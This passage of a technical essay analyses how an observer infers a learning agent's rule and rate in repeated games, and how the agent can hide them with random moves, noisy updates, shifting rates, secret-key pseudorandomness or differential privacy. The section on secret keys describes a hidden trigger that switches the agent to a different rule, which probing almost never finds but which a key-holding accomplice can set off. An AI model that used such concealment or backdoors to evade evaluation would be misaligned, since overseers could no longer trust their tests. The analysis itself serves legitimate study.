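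The hostile player could hide better if it knew that its opponent was not playing the equilibrium policy, but it can't safely experiment. Karabag and colleagues therefore have it learn the opponent's policy from recorded games with ordinary players. This takes far more data, because ordinary players rarely reach the situations that matter most to an attacker. Their guarantee requires roughly 10¹⁶ recorded games if the equilibrium divergence is 1 nat, the player accepts a 10% chance of losing, and the method must have a 95% chance of achieving a divergence within 0.1 nats of the best possible. In simulations of the chase, the evader learned to exploit a weak pursuer from far fewer games, but without a guarantee.

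## What different kinds of noise do to the inference

A learner can also protect itself without imitating anyone, by adding noise. Noise nearly always raises the number of interactions the counterpart needs. Whether it does more than that depends on where it enters, how many interactions the counterpart can get, and whether the thing it hides was worth knowing. (Every calculation in this section for which no source is named is original.)

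### How many observations separate two rules

Suppose the counterpart holds the payoff difference m steady, so that each candidate rule gives a fixed probability of Left and every move is an independent observation. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many such observations it takes to choose between two distributions P and Q. If both are equally likely beforehand and the chance of error must be at most δ, the number is, up to a constant factor,

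n ≈ ln(1/δ) / h², where h² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)).

The quantity h² is the *Hellinger divergence*. It is 0 when the rules make the same predictions and 1 when no move is possible under both. Because n depends on the logarithm of the chance of error, reducing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles n. Halving the gap between two similar predictions roughly quadruples n.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence calculation in the first section showed that 36 rounds at m = 10 typically favour a learning rate of 0.1 over 0.2 by 20 to 1, but the evidence from an unlucky run can be much weaker. The counterpart needs about 75 rounds to choose wrongly only 5% of the time.

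Pensia and colleagues also show that the logarithm can drop out when one rule is rare. Suppose ordinary learners never make a mistake, but one learner in a thousand is of a rare kind that makes mistakes in 2% of rounds. The counterpart can reduce its chance of misidentifying the learner to one in 10,000 by watching for 114 rounds, because a single mistake shows that the learner is the rare kind. If instead ordinary learners make these mistakes and the rare ones never do, the counterpart needs about 460 rounds, because it can identify a rare learner only from a long record without mistakes.

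A little noise makes giveaways of this kind much harder to detect. If all the learners in the first case make 10% of their moves at random, the ordinary ones err in 5% of rounds and the rare ones in 6.8%. The counterpart then needs nearly 5,000 rounds instead of 114. When one action is better by a point, each learner loses only 0.05 points per round because of the noise.

### Interactions and time

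Many interactions can happen in a short time, because a program may run in many places at once and a counterpart that meets several copies can combine what it learns from each.

In the matching game, a counterpart with one opponent needed 12 full sweeps, or 2,400 rounds, to estimate a rate of 0.1 with a standard error of 5%. With 24 fresh copies, it can play Left against each for 100 rounds, which also takes 2,400 interactions but only a twenty-fourth of the time. With a thousand copies, it needs just nine rounds against each. It finishes much sooner, but the total rises to 9,000 interactions because the first few moves of a new learner contain little information.

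*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews similar results for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the inputs and some noise. For the same total number of observations, many short runs can give better estimates than a few long ones. *Learning the Dynamics of Autonomous Linear Systems From Multiple Trajectories* (2022) applies this idea to systems that the observer cannot influence, estimating their equations from the outputs of many separate runs.

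Observing several copies of an agent helps a counterpart infer only what the copies share, such as a learning rule or rate. It doesn't reveal the private state of the particular copy the counterpart is about to exploit. A counterpart with a single opponent and a short game may run out of rounds before it can infer how that opponent learns.

### Random moves

Suppose the exponential-weights learner decides half its moves by tossing a fair coin and the rest as before, with η = 0.1. Its probability of Left is now ¼ + p/2, which always lies between 25% and 75%. The information about η in one round falls from m²p(1−p) to

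4m²u² / (3 + 4u), where u = p(1−p).

When the learner is undecided, this is a quarter of the old figure. When it is nearly sure, the loss is far greater, because the counterpart was learning from the learner's rare mistakes and can no longer pick them out. At m = 24, the learner used to choose the worse action 8% of the time and now chooses it 29% of the time, but 25 of those 29 percentage points are unrelated to η.

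| Share of random moves | Information per full sweep | Sweeps for a 5% standard error | Rounds | Learner's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,290 | 12 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,370 | 29 | 5,800 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 248 | 161 | 32,000 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 4,600 | 930,000 | 0.45 |

The last column assumes that one action is better by a point and that the learner would otherwise have settled on it. The counts assume that the counterpart knows the share of random moves. It can work out that share from the ends of each sweep, where a learner with no random moves would hardly ever make a mistake.

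The counterpart can reach the same precision in fewer rounds by holding m at its most informative value than by making full sweeps. With half the moves random, that value is about 16 instead of 24, and the counterpart needs about 7,100 rounds, compared with a little over 900 without noise. As before, this works only if the learner has no initial lean. With this much noise, both methods would take longer than a 5,000-round game against a single opponent. A counterpart with 325 copies would need only 50 rounds.

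Random moves therefore only delay the inference, unless every move is random. But they also change how the learner behaves, and so what the counterpart can gain. In the second game in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof, the counterpart wants the learner to answer Bottom with Left. The counterpart earns almost 0.5 per round if it knows the learner's preferences, and 0.1 if it doesn't and always plays Bottom.

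If the learner makes half its moves at random, these payoffs become 0.325 and about 0.39. Knowing the learner's preferences now adds 0.06 per round to the counterpart's payoff instead of 0.4, so a counterpart that loses 10 points by running an experiment needs 160 rounds to recover them instead of 25. The gain shrinks mainly because the uninformed counterpart does much better. A quarter of the learner's replies are now Left whatever the counterpart plays, so it gets much of the benefit without knowing the learner's preferences.

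### Noise inside the update

Noise may instead disturb what the learner remembers. If this happens to the forgetful learner from the matching game, its log-odds of Left, z, become

z′ = az + bu + w,

where a = 0.8 is the share it remembers, b = 0.2 is the size of its reaction, u is +1 after a Left by the counterpart and −1 after a Right, and w is a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. Each disturbance affects later moves as well, until the learner forgets it. The counterpart can no longer calculate z from its own moves.

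The fixed numbers a and b are a different matter. Tsiamis and colleagues give a classical result by Mann and Wald for the case without any input, z′ = az + w. If the observer sees z in every round, the standard error of its estimate of a approaches

√((1 − a²)/T)

after T rounds. The size of the noise makes no difference, because doubling every disturbance doubles every value of z and leaves the ratio between successive values unchanged. Without noise, z would stay at zero and an observer could learn nothing about a. The disturbances provide the persistent excitation that a counterpart would otherwise have to supply by probing.

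The formula also implies that long memories are easier to measure than short ones. Ichimura and Bracht found the same tendency in their simulated reinforcement learners, although they estimated the parameter from choices.

If the counterpart tosses a coin each round, it can also estimate b. The table shows how many rounds it needs for a standard error of 5%, assuming it sees z exactly.

| Size of the noise, σ | Rounds to estimate a | Rounds to estimate b |
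|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 113 | 400 |
| 1 | 216 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 225 | 250,000 |

More noise makes both estimates worse, but estimating a never takes more than 225 rounds. The number of rounds needed for b grows with the square of the noise, as does the number of probes in the method of Zhang and colleagues. Noise therefore hides how strongly the learner reacts to the counterpart much better than how quickly the learner forgets.

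For larger linear systems, the upper bound that Tsiamis and colleagues present is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variation in the state with the noise. A lower bound of nearly the same form shows that no estimation method could do much better. When the noise and the inputs reach some parts of the state only through other parts, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially with the number of internal quantities. A learner with many layers of memory, each fed only by the one before, might be hard to identify for this reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

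The learner cannot rely on keeping the amount of noise secret. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) estimates a stable system's equations and noise together from one run. The error in the equations shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N observations, the same rate as for standard methods. The counterpart may also start with a list of possible systems. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (2024) analyses this case for a single run with Gaussian noise of known size.

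These results assume that the observer sees the state. *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2019) analyses a system driven only by noise, which the observer sees only through noisy outputs. The errors in the estimated parameters still shrink as 1/√N. The observer also learns to build a *Kalman filter*, which tracks a hidden state by predicting it from the system's equations and correcting the prediction after each observation. *Sample Complexity of Kalman Filtering for Unknown Systems* (2019) studies how well such a filter works when its equations are estimates. A sequence of Lefts and Rights isn't a linear output with Gaussian noise, so these results are only a rough guide to inference from actions.

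There is a limit to how accurately a counterpart can track a learner's changing state, even if it can estimate the learner's fixed parameters ever more precisely. Suppose an exponential-weights learner with η = 0.1 misreads each payoff difference by a random amount with standard deviation 1. These errors randomly shift its log-odds by about 0.1 per round. While the learner is roughly undecided, each move reveals only a little about its log-odds. Even a counterpart that knows the rule, the rate and the noise level perfectly can track the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.44 at best, or about 11 percentage points in the probability of Left. Longer observation doesn't help, because new disturbances arrive as fast as the counterpart can detect the old ones. Observing copies of the learner doesn't help either, since each has its own disturbances.

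How much this protects the learner depends on the counterpart's aim. A counterpart needs to know the learner's current state if it wants to time its move for when the learner is most committed to the wrong action, but not if it commits to one mixed strategy and waits for the learner to respond. The counterpart that Zhang and colleagues describe commits in this way, so it can still steer a noisy learner if the game is long enough.

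### A learning rate that keeps changing

A learner could also draw a new learning rate at random every L rounds. Suppose it chooses 0.05 or 0.2 with equal probability and applies the current rate to all past payoffs, so its log-odds are always the current rate times m. If the counterpart holds m near 20, it needs about 15 rounds to identify the current rate with a 5% chance of error. The counterpart therefore knows the rate for almost the whole period when L is 1,000, but when L is 15 or less, the learner has replaced each rate by the time the counterpart identifies it.

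The counterpart can still learn how often the learner uses each rate. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies the same problem with coins. An observer sees t tosses of each of n coins, whose probabilities of heads are unknown. Suppose t is 2, and the four results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) each occur for about a quarter of the coins. Two tosses reveal almost nothing about any one coin, but the observer can infer that nearly all the coins are fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs.

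With t tosses per coin, an observer can estimate a single coin's probability with an error of order 1/√t but, given enough coins, can recover the distribution of probabilities with an error of order 1/t. The latter error is the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to shift to match the true ones. No number of coins can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), because the results depend only on the first t moments of the distribution, which different distributions can share. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood also achieves an error of order 1/t when t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of coins.

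The improvement requires a great many coins. Tian and colleagues prove a bound in which each extra toss per coin raises the number of coins required about ninefold. For a learner, each coin corresponds to a period with a new rate, so a single opponent may not provide enough.

A counterpart's one advantage over an observer of coins is that it can change m. Suppose the learner draws one of two rates every round. At m = 10, the two rates give Left probabilities of 62% and 88%, and the counterpart sees only the average, 75%. A fixed rate of 0.11 would produce the same record. At m = 50, though, a learner with this fixed rate would make a mistake in 0.4% of rounds, compared with 3.8% for the learner whose rate changes, so the counterpart could tell them apart in about 200 rounds.

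The learner hides only its current rate by changing it every round. Knowing that rate would help the counterpart predict the next move, since it could then give a probability of 62% or 88% instead of 75%. It would help little with steering, because both rates eventually lead the learner to the same action. For the same reason, the learner loses little by changing its rate. Copies of the learner reveal the current rate only if they all use the same rate at the same time.

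### Choices made with a secret key

The learner could choose between rates of 0.05 and 0.2 using a pseudorandom function of a secret key and the record of play, instead of drawing its rate at random. Anyone with the key can work out which rate the learner is using. A counterpart without the key can measure the learner's average response to payoffs, such as the 75% chance of Left at m = 10, as easily as before.

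If one-way functions exist, an agent can use a secret key to generate pseudorandom choices that hide as much from an efficient counterpart as truly random choices would, but no more. Any noticeable difference in the counterpart's score could be used to tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one. The advantage of a key is that its owner can reproduce every choice afterwards, or share the key with a partner who needs to predict them.

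The learner could also hide a reaction that almost never occurs, such as switching to a completely different rule whenever the first 40 bits of the function's output are all zero. The chance of this is about one in a trillion per round, whatever the counterpart plays, so a million rounds of probing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the switch. The average response would look normal. Without playing any rounds, someone with the key could search for a sequence of moves that triggers the switch. An ordinary counterpart would lose almost nothing by not knowing about the switch, but an accomplice who knew the sequence might gain a lot.

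The learner can't hide the part of its behaviour that earns it a good score. If the counterpart always plays Left, a learner that loses at most 1% of the available points has to play Left in at least 99% of rounds. The key can determine when it plays something else, but can't hide that the learner has learned to play Left.

### Limiting what each move reveals

*Differential privacy* measures how well noise protects a secret. Suppose the secret is which of two payoff tables the learner has. The learner is ε-private in a round if, after any record of play, no move is more than e^ε times as likely with one table as with the other. One move can then change the counterpart's odds between the two tables by a factor of at most e^ε.

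The protection weakens as the game goes on, because the factors multiply. After n rounds, the counterpart's odds may have changed by a factor of as much as e^(nε). With ε = 0.1, even odds could in principle become 20 to 1 in 30 rounds.

This worst case requires every move to favour the same table, which is very unlikely. If Left has a probability of 52.5% with one table and 47.5% with the other, each Left favours the first table by 0.1 nats and each Right favours the second by the same amount, so the two nearly cancel on average. The average evidence per round is at most ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about ε²/2 for small ε.

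| Rounds with ε = 0.1 | Largest possible change in the odds | Odds from the greatest possible average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 600 | 10²⁶ to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 150 to 1 |

These limits hold however the counterpart chooses its moves, because they apply after every possible record. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) includes a related result for independent samples from one of two fixed distributions. When the observer receives only a restricted report on each sample, adapting the form of later reports to earlier ones doesn't help. Copies with the same payoff table share the same protection, and each round with any of them uses some of it up, so one round with each of 600 copies can reveal as much as 600 rounds with one.

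Getting this protection from random moves can lose the learner many points, because it hides which action it prefers only by acting on that preference less often. A learner that makes half its moves at random may still be three times as likely to play Left with one table as with the other, so ε is 1.1. To guarantee an ε of 0.1, it has to make 95% of its moves at random and may lose 0.475 points per round.

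Hiding a single experience is much easier. If one past round had gone the other way, m would differ by 2, which changes an exponential-weights learner's log-odds by 2η. With η = 0.1, no move becomes more than e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely. The learner's usual random choice provides this protection without any added noise. The same experience also affects later moves, so the worst-case limit on their combined likelihood ratio passes 20 to 1 after 15 rounds. But if the counterpart always plays Left, the learner soon makes the same move almost every time, and its moves then reveal almost nothing more. Over an endless run, the total evidence about its first payoff averages only about 0.1 nats.

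A learner that is ε-private about its payoff table in every round also limits what the counterpart can gain by discovering the table. Suppose the learner's probabilities depend only on its payoff table and the counterpart's past moves, as with exponential weights, and the counterpart earns between 0 and 1 per round. For any fixed sequence of counterpart moves, replacing one possible payoff table with another changes the counterpart's expected payoff by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) per round, which is about ε/2 for small ε. A counterpart that plays the best sequence for the wrong table therefore earns at most twice this amount, or about ε, less per round than one that knows the right table.

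With ε = 0.1, the counterpart gains at most 0.1 points per round from knowing which table the learner has. This limit doesn't weaken over time, even though the counterpart may be almost certain of the table after a few thousand rounds.
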